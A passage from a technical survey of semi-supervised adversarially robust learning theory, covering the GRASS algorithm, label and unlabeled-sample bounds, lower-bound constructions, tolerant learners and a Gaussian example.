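The analysis resembles the one for the graph of datasets in the previous section. Suppose one pattern is true and each of the m + 1 points in turn is the unlabeled one. The learner errs once for each edge leading away from the true pattern. For a partial class of dimension VC_U, we can always direct the edges so that at most VC_U lead away from each pattern. The expected error on a new input is therefore at most VC_U/(m + 1).

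This procedure controls only the average over training samples. The version that Attias and colleagues used boosts such learners, and with probability at least 1 − δ it reaches error ε from on the order of (VC_U·log²(VC_U/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε labels. Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence*, removed the squared logarithm. They train the graph learner on the first t examples for every t from n/4 to n − 1 and combine the results, a technique that Hanneke and Shaeiri later applied to binomial bagging. With t examples the expected error is about VC_U/t. Adding these errors over all t from 1 to n would give a total that grows as VC_U·log n, but the last three quarters of the sequence contribute only a constant times VC_U. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the combined classifier is at most

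9.64·(VC_U + log(2/δ))/n.

Aden-Ali and colleagues proved this for partial classes in general. Applying their result to the functions h* reduces the number of labels GRASS needs to the order of (VC_U + log(1/δ))/ε, which matches the number needed when the learner knows the support.

### Fewer labels for ordinary accuracy

This first stage is also useful by itself, because it uses no unlabeled data and its classifier has small ordinary error. If some member of H has zero robust error, learning to classify unaltered inputs therefore takes only on the order of VC_U/ε labels, even when d is infinite. This holds even if there is no attacker, because assuming that the target would withstand one restricts which labelings are possible.

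Attias and colleagues note that this generalizes a familiar fact about linear classifiers. If the two classes lie at least r from the boundary, the number of labels needed depends on r and not on the number of coordinates. They also prove that proper learners cannot achieve this for every class. For each sample size, there is a class with VC_U = 1 such that every proper learner, on some source that a member of the class fits robustly, has ordinary error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

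### From an accurate classifier to a robust one

The classifier from the first stage, h₁, can be very fragile. Its guarantee covers natural inputs only. When an attacker presents an altered input z, h₁ treats z as though it were natural and looks at U(z), which may include many points that the source's own inputs never reach. GRASS therefore uses h₁ only to supply labels. The full procedure is:

1. Replace each member h of H by its partial version h*.
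2. Learn h₁ from the labeled sample, with ordinary error at most ε/3.
3. Use h₁ to label a separate unlabeled sample. Where h₁ is undefined, choose either label.
4. Run a supervised robust learner for the agnostic setting on the pseudo-labeled sample, with an allowed excess error of ε/3. Output its classifier, h₂.

Step 4 must minimize robust error, because if it minimized ordinary error on the pseudo-labels, it could return h₁. It must also use an agnostic learner, because h₁ gets some labels wrong and there may be no member of H that fits all the pseudo-labels.

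To bound the error of h₂, compare the real source with a pseudo-source that produces the same inputs but takes its labels from h₁. The argument has three parts:

- The target has zero robust error on the real source. On the pseudo-source it can fail only where h₁ is wrong, so its robust error there is at most ε/3.
- The robust learner comes within ε/3 of the best member of H, so h₂ has robust error at most 2ε/3 on the pseudo-source.
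- The two sources disagree on the label of at most a share ε/3 of inputs. Returning to the real labels therefore adds at most ε/3, which brings the total to ε.

For example, with an error target of 3%, the pseudo-labels may be wrong on 1% of inputs, and the robust learner may do 1 percentage point worse than the best classifier on those labels. Each learning stage fails with probability at most δ/2, so the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. When no classifier in H has zero robust error, the same argument gives a bound of 3η + ε.

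Urner, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David proposed a similar procedure for ordinary learning in 2011, as Attias and colleagues acknowledge. In ordinary learning, both stages depend on the same VC dimension, so the pseudo-labeled data does not lower the number of labels needed in the worst case. In robust learning, the first stage depends on a smaller dimension than the second.

The final classifier may have to be improper. Every label in the previous section's construction with flawed classifiers is 1, so unlabeled inputs are exactly as informative as labeled ones, and a proper learner fails just as it does with labels alone. A learner that knew the support could choose a classifier in the class whose flaws lie near inputs the source never produces. Attias and colleagues state this result about proper learners for a class with d = 0, but that must be a misprint. Such a class contains only one classifier,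 which a proper learner could output without any data, and the class in their proof has VC dimension at most 1.

### The bounds after 2026

Either of the two learners inside GRASS can be replaced, so a better learner for either task improves the whole algorithm. In 2022 the best bound for the robust stage came from the 2019 boosting learner of Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro. Applying it directly requires about d·d*/ε² unlabeled inputs. Attias and colleagues reduced this to d·d*/ε, up to logarithmic factors, by using the fact that the best member of H has robust error of at most ε/3 on the pseudo-labels.

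The agnostic bound of Hanneke and Shaeiri improves this further. The following calculation combines their theorem with that of Attias and colleagues and is not itself a theorem in either paper. On the pseudo-source, η is at most ε/3. Suppose their learner may fail with probability δ/2 and receives m = c·(d + log(2/δ))/ε examples for some number c. The first term of their bound, √(η(d + log(2/δ))/m), is then at most ε/√(3c) and the second, (d + log(2/δ))/m, is ε/c, so both shrink in proportion to ε. A large enough fixed c brings their sum, multiplied by the constant in the theorem, below the allowed ε/3. GRASS therefore needs only on the order of

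(d + log(1/δ))/ε

unlabeled inputs. If the constant in the theorem were 1, c = 8 would be enough. For d = 10, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, this gives about 11,000 unlabeled inputs. A bound of the form (d + log(2/δ))/(ε/3)², which ignores how small η is, would give about 1.2 million.

The table shows the worst-case bounds for a class with VC dimension d, omitting constants, logarithmic factors and terms that depend on δ.

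| | With the learners of 2022 | With the learners of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, supervised robust learner | d·d*/ε | d/ε |
| Labels, GRASS with an ordinary first stage | d/ε | d/ε |
| Labels, GRASS with partial concepts | VC_U/ε | VC_U/ε |
| Unlabeled inputs, GRASS | d·d*/ε | d/ε |

The second row refers to a simpler version of GRASS that skips the partial concepts and learns h₁ from H by ordinary means. Attias and colleagues called even this version an exponential improvement, because it needed about d/ε labels while the bound for supervised robust learners could be exponential in d. A supervised learner can now reach the same robust error with d/ε labels and no unlabeled data, so the simpler version no longer has that advantage.

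The full version still has an advantage for classes and attackers with a small VC_U. The lower bound of RS_U/ε labels for supervised robust learners, from the previous section, still holds. With the learner of Aden-Ali and colleagues in the first stage, GRASS needs fewer labels than those learners by a factor of at least a constant times RS_U/VC_U, without the logarithmic loss of the 2022 version. If the attacker cannot change the inputs, VC_U equals d and GRASS saves no labels.

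Two lower bounds limit any semi-supervised learner:

- Even with unlimited unlabeled data, it needs on the order of (VC_U + log(1/δ))/ε labels.
- By the label-discarding argument, its labeled and unlabeled examples together must number at least on the order of (RS_U + log(1/δ))/ε.

GRASS now matches the first bound up to a constant. It uses on the order of d/ε examples in total, so it matches the second bound only when RS_U is close to d.

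### Touching balls

An example that Montasser and colleagues introduced in 2019, and Attias and colleagues reused, shows the gap between VC_U and RS_U. It has 1,000 pairs of inputs, a_i and b_i, and an attacker who can move an input anywhere within a ball of radius r around it. The two balls in a pair touch at a single point u_i, and balls from different pairs do not meet. Every classifier in H outputs 1 on the ball around a_i and 0 on the ball around b_i, except at the touching points, where H contains a classifier for every possible combination of the 1,000 labels.

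The sentence after the formulas in the 2019 proof makes clear that this is the intended class. The formulas in both papers contain a slip that gives every touching point the label 1. Under these formulas, no member of the class would output 0 on a whole ball, so RS_U would be 0.

For each pair, the source produces only one of the two inputs, either a_i with label 1 or b_i with label 0, and the learner does not know in advance which one. All pairs are equally likely. The attacker moves every input to its touching point, so a robust classifier must output 1 at u_i if the source uses a_i and 0 if it uses b_i. One member of H does this for every pair, so the setting is realizable.

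A supervised learner finds out about a pair only when one of its examples comes from that pair. After m labeled examples, it has missed any given pair with probability (1 − 1/1,000)^m, or about e^(−m/1000), and at the touching point of a missed pair it can only guess. Its expected robust error is therefore about

½·e^(−m/1000).

With 1,000 labels the error is about 18%. Reducing it to 5% takes about 2,303 labels.

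The labels are not needed for this, because an unlabeled input at a_i shows that the source uses a_i, and every member of H already outputs 1 there. So 2,303 unlabeled inputs give the same robust error. In GRASS, the partial version of each member outputs either 1 or undefined at a_i, and either 0 or undefined at b_i. Since only one defined label is possible at each input, VC_U is 0, and h₁ labels every natural input correctly without training data. The 1,000 touching points can take every combination of labels, so RS_U and d are both 1,000.

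The example also shows why h₁ can't be the final classifier. At a touching point u_i, h₁ uses the ball of radius r around u_i, which contains both a_i and b_i. Every member of H gives those two points different labels, so they are all undefined at u_i, and h₁'s label there is arbitrary.

Without an attacker, this source would require no data, since every member of H labels all of its inputs correctly, but learning robustly requires 2,303 examples. This difference is consistent with the 2026 bounds, which concern worst cases. For ordinary learning, the worst source for this class would produce the touching points themselves, with arbitrary labels, and would also require on the order of d/ε labeled examples.

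A small change makes the example more typical by making labels necessary. Suppose we add 10 inputs whose balls touch no others, and H can label each of these balls 0 or 1 as a whole, in every combination. VC_U becomes 10 and RS_U becomes 1,010. If the source produces the 10 isolated inputs half of the time and the 1,000 pairs the other half, evenly within each group, a supervised learner needs about 3,220 labels for a robust error of 5%. A semi-supervised learner can reach the same error with 65 labels and 3,600 unlabeled inputs. The labels reduce the error from the isolated inputs to about 1%, and all 3,665 inputs together reduce the error from the pairs to about 4%. The semi-supervised learner uses about 14% more examples in total, but about 50 times fewer labels.

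### The same gap for linear classifiers

Linear classifiers contain the same touching-ball structure as the class designed around it. In a space with p coordinates, a linear classifier's boundary through the origin is flat and has p − 1 perpendicular directions. The construction marks one point along each direction, all at the same distance from the origin, and places a ball of radius r at each point so that it touches the boundary from above or below. The ball's center is the natural input, with label 1 if it lies above the boundary and 0 if below.

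The two possible balls at a spot touch each other there, as a_i and b_i did. Because the spots lie in perpendicular directions, a slight tilt can lower the table at the spots with balls above and raise it at the spots with balls below, in any combination. For a small angle θ, the table moves at each spot by an amount proportional to θ, while the movement required to clear a ball grows only as θ². A small enough tilt therefore separates the table from all the balls. For each of the 2^(p−1) arrangements, some linear classifier is thus robustly correct, so RS_U is at least p − 1.

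For r = 0.1 and p = 10,000, every supervised robust learner therefore needs on the order of 10,000/ε labels on its worst source. The first stage of GRASS needs on the order of 100/ε, because VC_U is about 1/r², or 100. The labels only have to show which side of the table is which. GRASS finds the exact tilt from unlabeled inputs, and it needs on the order of 10,000/ε of those.

This saving depends on natural inputs whose radius-r balls touch the target's boundary. If every natural input were at least 2r from the boundary, and the attacker could still move inputs only by r, the learner would not have to find the boundary's tilt so exactly. Standard margin bounds would then give a supervised learner a small robust error from a number of labels that does not grow with p.

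## When no classifier in the class is perfect

Attias and colleagues' saving in labels relies on some classifier in H having zero robust error. Real data rarely allows this, because some labels are wrong and some inputs of different classes lie so close together that an attacker can turn either into the same altered input. The best classifier in H then has a robust error η above zero. GRASS still guarantees a robust error of at most 3η + ε, but a supervised learner with enough labels reaches η + ε.

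### Where the factor of 3 comes from

The steps of GRASS stay the same, except that the first learner must now also tolerate examples that no classifier fits. Because an undefined output counts as an error, the ordinary error of h* equals the robust error of h. The best partial classifier therefore has error η, and the rest follows from that:

1. The first stage returns h₁ with ordinary error of at most η + ε/3.
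2. On the pseudo-labeled source, the best member of H fails only where it already failed or where h₁ gives a wrong label. Its robust error there is at most 2η + ε/3.
3. The robust learner comes within ε/3 of that, so h₂ has robust error of at most 2η + 2ε/3 on the pseudo-labels.
4. The pseudo-labels differ from the real ones on at most a share η + ε/3 of inputs, which brings the total to 3η + ε.

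With η = 4% and ε = 3%, these bounds are 5%, 9%, 10% and 15%.

In the first stage, Attias and colleagues find the largest part of the labeled sample that some partial classifier fits, then boost the graph learner on that part. The resulting vote makes no more training errors than the best partial classifier. This stage needs on the order of VC_U/ε² labels, up to a squared logarithmic factor.

The unlabeled sample must be large enough for the robust learner to handle a source on which the best classifier has error of about 2η. In 2022 this took about d·d*/ε² inputs. The bound of Hanneke and Shaeiri reduces the number to the order of (d + log(1/δ))·(η/ε² + 1/ε). If the constant in their theorem were 1, d = 10, ε = 1% and δ = 5% would require about 110,000 unlabeled inputs at η = 4%, ten times as many as at η = 0.

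The first stage cannot return a member of the partial class. If h₁ were the partial version of some h in H, then h itself would have robust error at most η + ε/3, and the second stage would be unnecessary. The learners for partial classes instead return majority votes, which need not be robust.

The guarantee can also be much better than 3η + ε. If β is the ordinary error of h₁, the steps above give a total of at most η + 2β + ε/3, so the factor of 3 appears only when β is as large as η. Suppose the best classifier has a robust error of 30%, mostly because of the attacker, and h₁ mislabels only 5% of natural inputs. The bound is then about 40% instead of 90%. The learner can estimate β on held-out labeled examples. With 1,000 of them, it can estimate an error rate of 5% to within about 1.4 percentage points.

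### Comparison with labels alone

When η = 4%, the error is guaranteed to be at most 12% + ε for GRASS and 4% + ε for Hanneke and Shaeiri's supervised learner, which needs on the order of d/ε² labels. When η = 30%, these bounds rise to 90% + ε and 30% + ε.

With two classes, a guarantee of at most 90% error is worthless, because the better of the two constant classifiers is wrong on at most half of the inputs and an attacker cannot change its output. The worst-case guarantee of GRASS is therefore uninformative once η reaches 1/6, or about 17%.

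For smaller η, the comparison depends on the number of labels. Ignoring constants and δ, the supervised bound with m labels is η + √(ηd/m) + d/m. This equals 3η at m = d/η, so the supervised learner has the better guarantee when it has more than d/η labels. For the linear classifiers of the previous section, with 10,000 coordinates and an attack radius of 0.1, d/η is about 250,000 labels when η is 4%. This threshold grows without bound as η approaches zero, which is why no such limit appeared in the realizable setting.

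### Why label noise removes the benefit

In the realizable setting, an unlabeled input x rules out every classifier that is not constant on U(x). When η is above zero, even the best classifier may change its output on U(x), so an unlabeled input no longer rules out any classifier.

In the touching-balls example, every member of H outputs 1 around a_i and 0 around b_i. The source produced only one input of each pair, and a learner that saw it could choose the right label for the touching point u_i. If the source produces both, the attacker can move either one to u_i, so a member of H can be robust on only one of them.

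If a_i always has label 1 and b_i always has label 0, the learner should give up the rarer input, which it can identify by counting unlabeled inputs. If the labels are noisy, it may be better to give up the more frequent input because its label is usually wrong, but the learner needs labeled data to find this out.

### Reaching η + ε

Attias and colleagues state that for every class, a learner that reaches error η + ε needs on the order of (RS_U + log(1/δ))/ε² labels, even if it knows the input distribution exactly. Montasser and colleagues proved the same lower bound for supervised learners.

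Their proof sketch does not prove the part about a known distribution. It uses pairs like a_i and b_i whose labels never vary. In each pair, one input is slightly more frequent than the other, and a hidden bit determines which. A learner with only labeled data needs on the order of 1/ε² examples from each pair to find its bit, but a learner that knows the input distribution can determine every bit without any labels.

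A different construction, not in the paper, does establish it for some classes. It adds two inputs, c and c′, to 1,000 touching pairs. Every member of H outputs 1 on U(c), which shares a point with every U(a_i), and 0 on U(c′), which shares a point with every U(b_i). The source produces c with label 1 a third of the time, c′ with label 0 a third of the time, and one of the 2,000 paired inputs, chosen uniformly, the rest of the time.

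Any classifier that fails on c or c′ has a robust error of at least a third, which is worse than the best member of H. A good classifier must therefore output 1 at the point that U(c) shares with each U(a_i), so it cannot be robustly correct on a_i when the label is 0. Likewise, it cannot be robustly correct on b_i when the label is 1. Without these constraints, an improper learner could output one label on both balls of a pair, which no member of H does.

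Now suppose a hidden bit for each pair determines whether both inputs have label 1 with probability ½ + α or ½ − α. The classifier should keep a_i in the first case and b_i in the second. The wrong choice raises the error by α times the pair's weight. Finding the right one takes on the order of 1/α² labels from that pair. Knowing the input distribution doesn't help, because all paired inputs are equally frequent whatever the bits are. With α set to a suitable multiple of ε, the learner needs on the order of 1,000/ε² labels.

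For this class, as for the original touching balls, RS_U is 1,000 and VC_U is 0. A number of labels based on VC_U therefore cannot be enough to reach error η + ε, however much unlabeled data there is.

### No factor below 3/2

When the noise is stronger, the same class prevents a learner with few labels from reaching even the weaker target of 1.1η + ε. Suppose a coin flip decides, for each pair, whether both inputs always have label 1 or both always have label 0. In the first case, no member of H can robustly label b_i correctly, and in the second case, none can robustly label a_i correctly.

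The best member of H gives up that input in every pair and so loses half of the pairs' weight, which makes η 1/6. A learner that has no label from a pair has to guess which input to keep. It loses half of the pair's weight if it guesses right and all of it if it guesses wrong. On average it loses three quarters of the pairs' weight, for a robust error of 25%, which is 1.5 times η.

A label helps only with the pair it comes from, so with a million pairs, 1,000 labels help with about 330 of them and leave the error almost unchanged. Since VC_U is 0 for any number of pairs, no number of labels that depends only on VC_U, ε and δ can guarantee a factor below 3/2.

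Attias and colleagues gave the original version of this argument without c and c′. In each pair, the best classifier has error 1/2 and a learner that guesses has error 3/4. This comparison holds only for learners that choose among the labelings in H. An improper learner can match the best member by outputting the more common label everywhere, which gives an error of at most about 1/2. Adding c and c′ makes the error of that strategy too high.

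They also state the result for every η up to 1/2. It cannot hold for η above 1/3, because 1.5η would then exceed the 50% error that a constant classifier achieves.

Their paper states the result in two ways. In the theorem, a factor below 3/2 requires at least on the order of VC_U/ε² labels, which leaves open whether that many would be enough. In the introduction, an error of (3/2 − γ)η + ε is unavoidable for any γ > 0 when the number of labels is on the order of VC_U. The construction supports the introduction's stronger version.

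At η = 4%, the lower bound is 6% and GRASS guarantees 12% + ε.

### Between 3/2 and 3

Attias and colleagues left the best possible factor as an open question, and no later paper appears to have narrowed the range for arbitrary perturbation sets. The closest is by Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*. They make the problem easier by comparing the learner with the best classifier in H against a slightly stronger attacker, one with radius (1 + γ)r instead of r. This allows them to check robustness on a finite grid of points. Their agnostic learner works as follows:

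1. Run RERM on the unlabeled sample once for every possible way of labeling it, and collect the results as candidates.
2. Go through the candidates, starting with those that are constant on the most perturbation sets. Discard a candidate if it agrees with one already kept wherever both are constant.
3. Among those kept, choose the one with the fewest robust errors on the labeled sample. To label a new input, use that classifier's output at the nearest grid point.

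The procedure is far too slow to run, since 50 unlabeled inputs already have about 10¹⁵ labelings. But it keeps few candidates, because any two must robustly disagree somewhere in the sample. The number of labels it needs therefore depends mainly on the whole-set dimension, computed for the grid, and not on d. Ashtiani and colleagues prove a guarantee of 3η + ε, with the same factor of 3 as GRASS.

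Counting more carefully in the same argument gives 2η + ε, although the paper does not state this. Let u be the share of inputs where the best candidate is not constant on the perturbation set, and v the share where it is constant but wrong, so u + v is about η. If step 2 discards this candidate, it keeps another, g, that is at least as robust and agrees with it wherever both are constant.

The candidate g is not constant on at most a share u of inputs. Where g is constant but wrong, the best candidate must also fail, which adds at most u + v. The total is at most 2u + v ≤ 2η. Ashtiani and colleagues get 3η in their proof sketch because they add the best candidate's whole error to the share of inputs where the two candidates may differ, which counts u once too often.

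The extra loss is at most u, so it disappears when the best classifier fails only because of wrong labels and never because the attacker can change its output. In the example with a million pairs, every failure occurs because the attacker can change the output, and u equals η.

The same count works without the stronger comparison attacker if each input has a limited number of altered versions, because the learner can then check them all without a grid. The construction behind the 3/2 bound also works with finite perturbation sets, so the best factor for these sets lies between 3/2 and 2. For arbitrary perturbation sets, the best proven factor is still 3.

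## Simpler semi-supervised learners under extra assumptions

Both stages of GRASS use complicated subroutines. Two learners, from 2020 and 2025, avoid them by assuming more about the class or the attacker.

### Labels for accuracy, unlabeled inputs for stability

Call a classifier unstable at x if it is not constant on U(x). Unlabeled inputs are enough to reveal instability. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, built a learner on this fact. It returns any member of H that

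- gives the right label to every labeled example, and
- is stable at every unlabeled input.

In the realizable setting, the target meets both conditions, so the search always has a solution. The learner is proper and needs neither pseudo-labels nor voting.

A classifier's margin area is the set of inputs where it is unstable. The margin areas of all classifiers in H form a class of sets whose VC dimension is M. For thresholds on a line and an attacker who can shift an input by up to 1, the margin area of a threshold at t runs from t − 1 to t + 1. Such an interval can contain both, either or neither of two nearby points, but it cannot contain the outer two of three points without the middle one, so M = 2. For linear classifiers and attacks of radius r, the margin area is a slab of width 2r around the boundary, and M is at most on the order of p.

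The extra assumption is that M is finite. With about M/ε unlabeled inputs, every classifier that is unstable on more than a share ε of inputs is then very likely to be unstable at one of the sampled ones. Similarly, with about d/ε labeled inputs, every classifier whose ordinary error exceeds ε is very likely to misclassify one of them. A classifier that fits all the labels and is stable at every sampled unlabeled input therefore very likely has robust error of at most 2ε. These sample sizes omit logarithmic factors.

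RERM also succeeds from labels alone when M is finite, but its bound grows with d + M. Unlabeled inputs replace the labels needed for the M term. This saves few labels for linear classifiers, where M is not much larger than d, but many for the class of flawed classifiers, where d = 1. Each flawed classifier has flaws near m of the 3m inputs, so M = m. If m = 1,000 and the source produces 2,000 of the inputs equally often, the learner will have missed about 5% of those 2,000 after 6,000 unlabeled inputs. The classifier it chooses can have flaws only near the inputs it missed, so its robust error is at most about 5%.

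The bound of d/ε labels was a large improvement in 2020, but the 2026 supervised learners achieve it without any condition on M. For the flawed classifiers, binomial bagging reaches an expected robust error of 5% with at most 1,200 labeled examples, however large m is. The 2020 learner still has the advantage of returning a single member of H, whereas bagging returns a vote that can require d* training runs. It also saves labels among proper learners, since a proper learner with only m labeled examples fails on this class.

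If M is infinite, no finite unlabeled sample is guaranteed to reveal every unstable classifier. For this case, Ashtiani and colleagues assume that the learner knows the exact share of inputs in each margin area. A proper learner then needs only about d/ε labels, but no real sample provides these exact shares.

### When no classifier is both accurate and stable

The argument needs one classifier that is both accurate and stable. Suppose two classifiers each mislabel a third of the inputs and are each unstable on a third. If the first classifier's mistakes fall exactly where it is unstable, its robust error is a third. If only half of the second classifier's mistakes fall where it is unstable, its robust error is a half. A learner that knows only each classifier's error rate and the size of its margin area, where it is unstable, cannot tell which has the lower robust error, because that also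 depends on how much the mistakes overlap with the margin area. Ashtiani and colleagues prove this with a domain of seven points. With an eighth point, they show that the problem remains even if one member of H is perfectly accurate and another is perfectly stable.

They also give a learner for the case where some member of H has zero ordinary error. It first finds an accurate classifier from about d/ε labels, then treats that classifier's labels as correct and chooses the member of H with the lowest robust error against them. GRASS uses the same pseudo-labeling idea, but here the learner knows the input distribution exactly.

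This gives a robust error of η + ε, which GRASS cannot guarantee when labels are noisy. For example, with the threshold at 5 and inputs spread evenly between 0 and 10, η is 20% entirely because of the attacker.

The bound η + 2β + ε/3 from the previous section shows that GRASS with an ordinary first stage gives the same guarantee from finite samples. It needs about d/ε labels and d·(η/ε² + 1/ε) unlabeled inputs. For η = 20% and ε = 1%, ignoring constants, it needs 100d labels and 2,100d unlabeled inputs, compared with 2,100d labels in the supervised bound.

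This advantage still holds after the 2026 results. In the previous section's example of touching balls whose two inputs differ slightly in frequency, a supervised learner needs on the order of d/ε² labels, and unlabeled inputs can replace all of them.

### From finite checks to tolerance

The 2020 learner must decide whether a classifier is constant on U(x), which usually contains infinitely many points. Ashtiani and colleagues studied this problem when a checker can query the classifier but not inspect it. If the classifier splits the plane along a straight line and U(x) is a diamond around x, querying the four corners is enough. If U(x) is a disc, no deterministic checker can always decide with a fixed number of queries for the same kind of classifier, because the line may cut off a sliver of the disc between two queried points.

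The checker can avoid the problem by using two radii. It looks at the classifier's labels on the corners of a regular polygon that contains the disc of radius r and lies inside the disc of radius (1 + γ)r. If all the corners get the same label, the classifier is constant on the smaller disc. If two corners get different labels, it is not constant on the larger one. The checker may give either answer when the line crosses the larger disc but misses the smaller one. The number of corners needed grows as 1/√γ, and 8 are enough for γ = 0.1 and 23 for γ = 0.01.

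Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, applied the same relaxation to learning. A tolerant learner's robust error against attacks of radius r must be at most ε more than the best robust error that H achieves against attacks of radius (1 + γ)r. They argue that the exact radius is somewhat arbitrary, since people believe that small changes should not alter a label but do not know exactly how small. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) extends the definition to perturbation sets of any shape by adding every point within a distance γ of the set.

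The relaxation can make the target much easier. Suppose inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 4 and from 6 to 10, and r = 1. The threshold at 5 has zero robust error at radius 1. At radius 1.1 the attacker can succeed on inputs between 3.9 and 4 and between 6 and 6.1, so the best robust error is 2.5%. At radius 1.5 it is 12.5%.

In return, one run of RERM is enough. In the realizable version, Ashtiani and colleagues (2025) run RERM at the larger radius and give each new input the classifier's majority label within distance γr. An attacker who moves an input to z succeeds only if the classifier is wrong on at least half of the small ball around z. That ball lies inside the larger ball around the natural input and makes up a share (γ/(1 + γ))^p of its volume, so small isolated errors cannot change the majority label. The number of labels needed grows with the logarithm of the inverse of this share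 and is about d·(log d + p·log(1 + 1/γ))/ε.

Some smoothing step of this kind is necessary. Ashtiani and colleagues construct a class with d = 1 whose members have flaws arbitrarily close to natural inputs. Changing the radius does not change which inputs these flaws make vulnerable, so no proper learner succeeds for any γ.

As Montasser points out, the 2026 supervised bound improves on this one even though its target is harder.

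### The 2025 semi-supervised learner

The agnostic semi-supervised learner of Ashtiani and colleagues, described in the previous section, has a simpler realizable version, which assumes that some member of H has zero robust error at radius (1 + γ)r. It again runs RERM on all 2ⁿ labelings of n unlabeled inputs, but it keeps only the classifiers that make no robust errors on their own labeling, so it does not have to compare candidates with one another. It then uses the labeled sample to pick the best of them, checking only grid points within (1 + γ)r of each input. The grid is fine enough that every point lies within γr of a grid point.

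The learner does not know the true labels of the unlabeled sample, but they are among the labelings it tries. Given the true labels, RERM returns a classifier that is robust on most inputs if n is large enough. The learner then needs the labeled sample only to choose this classifier, or one about as good, from the list.

The list is short because H can robustly fit few labelings. Let VC_V be the whole-set dimension at radius (1 + γ)r, which is at most VC_U. By Sauer's lemma, H can robustly fit at most about n^VC_V labelings of the sample. For thresholds it is at most n + 1. Choosing among N candidates takes about log N/ε labels, so the learner needs on the order of

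(VC_V·log n + log(1/δ))/ε

labels. The theorem in the paper has 1/ε² instead, and its proof ends with 1/ε and an extra factor that grows with p. Neither is needed, because the learner chooses from a finite list.

The learner gives each new input the label of its nearest grid point, which extends the guarantee from the grid to every attack. An attacked input z is within r of the natural input x, and the nearest grid point is within γr of z. So that grid point is within (1 + γ)r of x, the range the learner checks.

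The input dimension enters through the grid. The number of grid points around an input grows exponentially with p. With γ = 0.1 there are about 190 in two dimensions and about 6 trillion in ten. The sample size depends on the logarithm of this number, so the learner needs about

d·p·(log(1 + 1/γ) + log p)/ε

unlabeled inputs. The labels depend on p only through log n, apart from any effect of p on VC_V.

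Ashtiani and colleagues call the output almost proper. It is one member of H, except that its boundary follows the edges of the grid cells. At every input, it gives a label that this member gives somewhere within distance γr of that input. GRASS instead outputs a combination of many members of H, which need not resemble any of them.

For linear classifiers with p = 10,000, r = 0.1, γ = 0.1 and ε = 1%, VC_V is about 83. Ignoring constants, the bounds give about 200,000 labels and more than 20 billion unlabeled inputs, compared with 10,000 labels and a million unlabeled inputs for GRASS.

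### How tolerance shrinks the benefit of unlabeled data

Unlabeled data saved the most labels when natural inputs lay exactly r from the boundary, but tolerance rules out these cases. In the touching-balls example, the larger ball around a_i contains part of the ball around b_i, where every member of H outputs 0. No member is therefore robust at radius (1 + γ)r on any input, so the best robust error at that radius is 100% and the tolerant guarantee is vacuous.

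For linear classifiers, tolerance also helps the supervised learner, because it leaves a margin of γr. If natural inputs have length at most 1, standard margin bounds imply that this learner needs at most about 1/((γr)²ε) labels. The semi-supervised bound is about 1/(((1 + γ)r)²ε), so unlabeled data reduces the number of labels by a factor of at most about ((1 + γ)/γ)². This factor is 121 for γ = 0.1 and 4 for γ = 1.

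In the agnostic setting, the 2025 learner needs on the order of 1/ε² labels and unlabeled inputs. Its guarantee is 3η + ε, where η is measured at the larger radius. In the example with a gap between 4 and 6, η is zero at radius 1 and 2.5% at radius 1.1, so the guarantee is 7.5% + ε, while a supervised learner without tolerance can reach ε.

### What can run with existing training methods

The table compares the learners in the realizable setting, omitting constants, logarithmic factors and δ.

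| | GRASS, with the best current subroutines | 2020 learner | 2025 learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Some member of H is robust | Some member of H is robust, and M is finite | Some member of H is robust at radius (1 + γ)r |
| Labels | VC_U/ε | d/ε | VC_V/ε |
| Unlabeled inputs | d/ε | M/ε | d·p/ε |
| Output | A vote over many classifiers | A member of H | A member of H, rounded to a grid |
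| Subroutines | A learner for partial classes and an agnostic robust learner | A search for an accurate and stable member | RERM on every labeling |

The 2025 learner is the simplest to describe but the hardest to run. It can be run with less computation by adding the unlabeled inputs one at a time and extending only the labelings that H can still fit robustly. For thresholds and 1,000 unlabeled inputs, this takes about a million runs of RERM instead of 2^1000. But the number of runs still grows roughly as n^(VC_V + 1), and for a neural network each run would be a round of adversarial training.

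Engineers could approximate the 2020 learner with one training run. They would add a penalty to the usual loss on labeled inputs, charged for each unlabeled input where an attack changes the network's output. The theorem would not cover the result, because gradient training may not find a network that meets both conditions and attacks may miss some perturbations that change the output.

Ashtiani and colleagues also suggest keeping the two stages of GRASS but replacing the second with their tolerant supervised learner. If the first stage is ordinary training, a practical version would train a classifier on the labeled data, pseudo-label the unlabeled inputs, run adversarial training once at a slightly larger radius, and smooth the result. Because the pseudo-labels contain errors, the proof requires RERM to check a finite set of points around each input, which adversarial training only approximates.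 With ordinary training, the first stage also requires about d/ε labels, no fewer than a supervised learner needs. The smaller label counts in the table, VC_U/ε and VC_V/ε, depend on subroutines that nobody can yet run on a large network.

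## A Gaussian example where the saving can be calculated

The guarantees for GRASS and its simpler relatives hold for every data source. For one simple source, researchers have calculated how many labels unlabeled data saves, using a learner that only has to average its training inputs.

### Two clouds of inputs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a data source that first picks a label y, +1 or −1, with equal probability. The input x has p coordinates and equals yμ plus noise, where μ is a fixed vector that the learner does not know. The noise in each coordinate is Gaussian with variance σ², so the inputs form two round clouds centered at μ and −μ. The attacker may change every coordinate by up to r.

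Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, set the scale so that μ has length √p and σ² = √(n₀p), with r below ½. They fix n₀ in advance, and it is roughly the number of labels needed for modest ordinary accuracy.

Take n₀ = 10, p = 10⁹ and r = 0.25, and let every coordinate of μ be 1. Then σ² is 100,000, so the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of about 316, compared with a signal of size 1. The label can be predicted almost perfectly from all billion coordinates together, even though each one gives almost no information about it.

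A linear classifier outputs the sign of a weighted sum of the input's coordinates. The average input lies (√p/σ) cos θ standard deviations on the correct side of the boundary, where θ is the angle between the weights and μ. In the example √p/σ is 100, so the ideal weights, μ itself, put the average input 100 standard deviations from the boundary.

The attacker's best move is to shift every coordinate by r, up or down depending on the sign of its weight. This reduces the distance by at most r√p/σ, which is 25 standard deviations here. That leaves 75 for the ideal classifier, so its robust error is practically zero.

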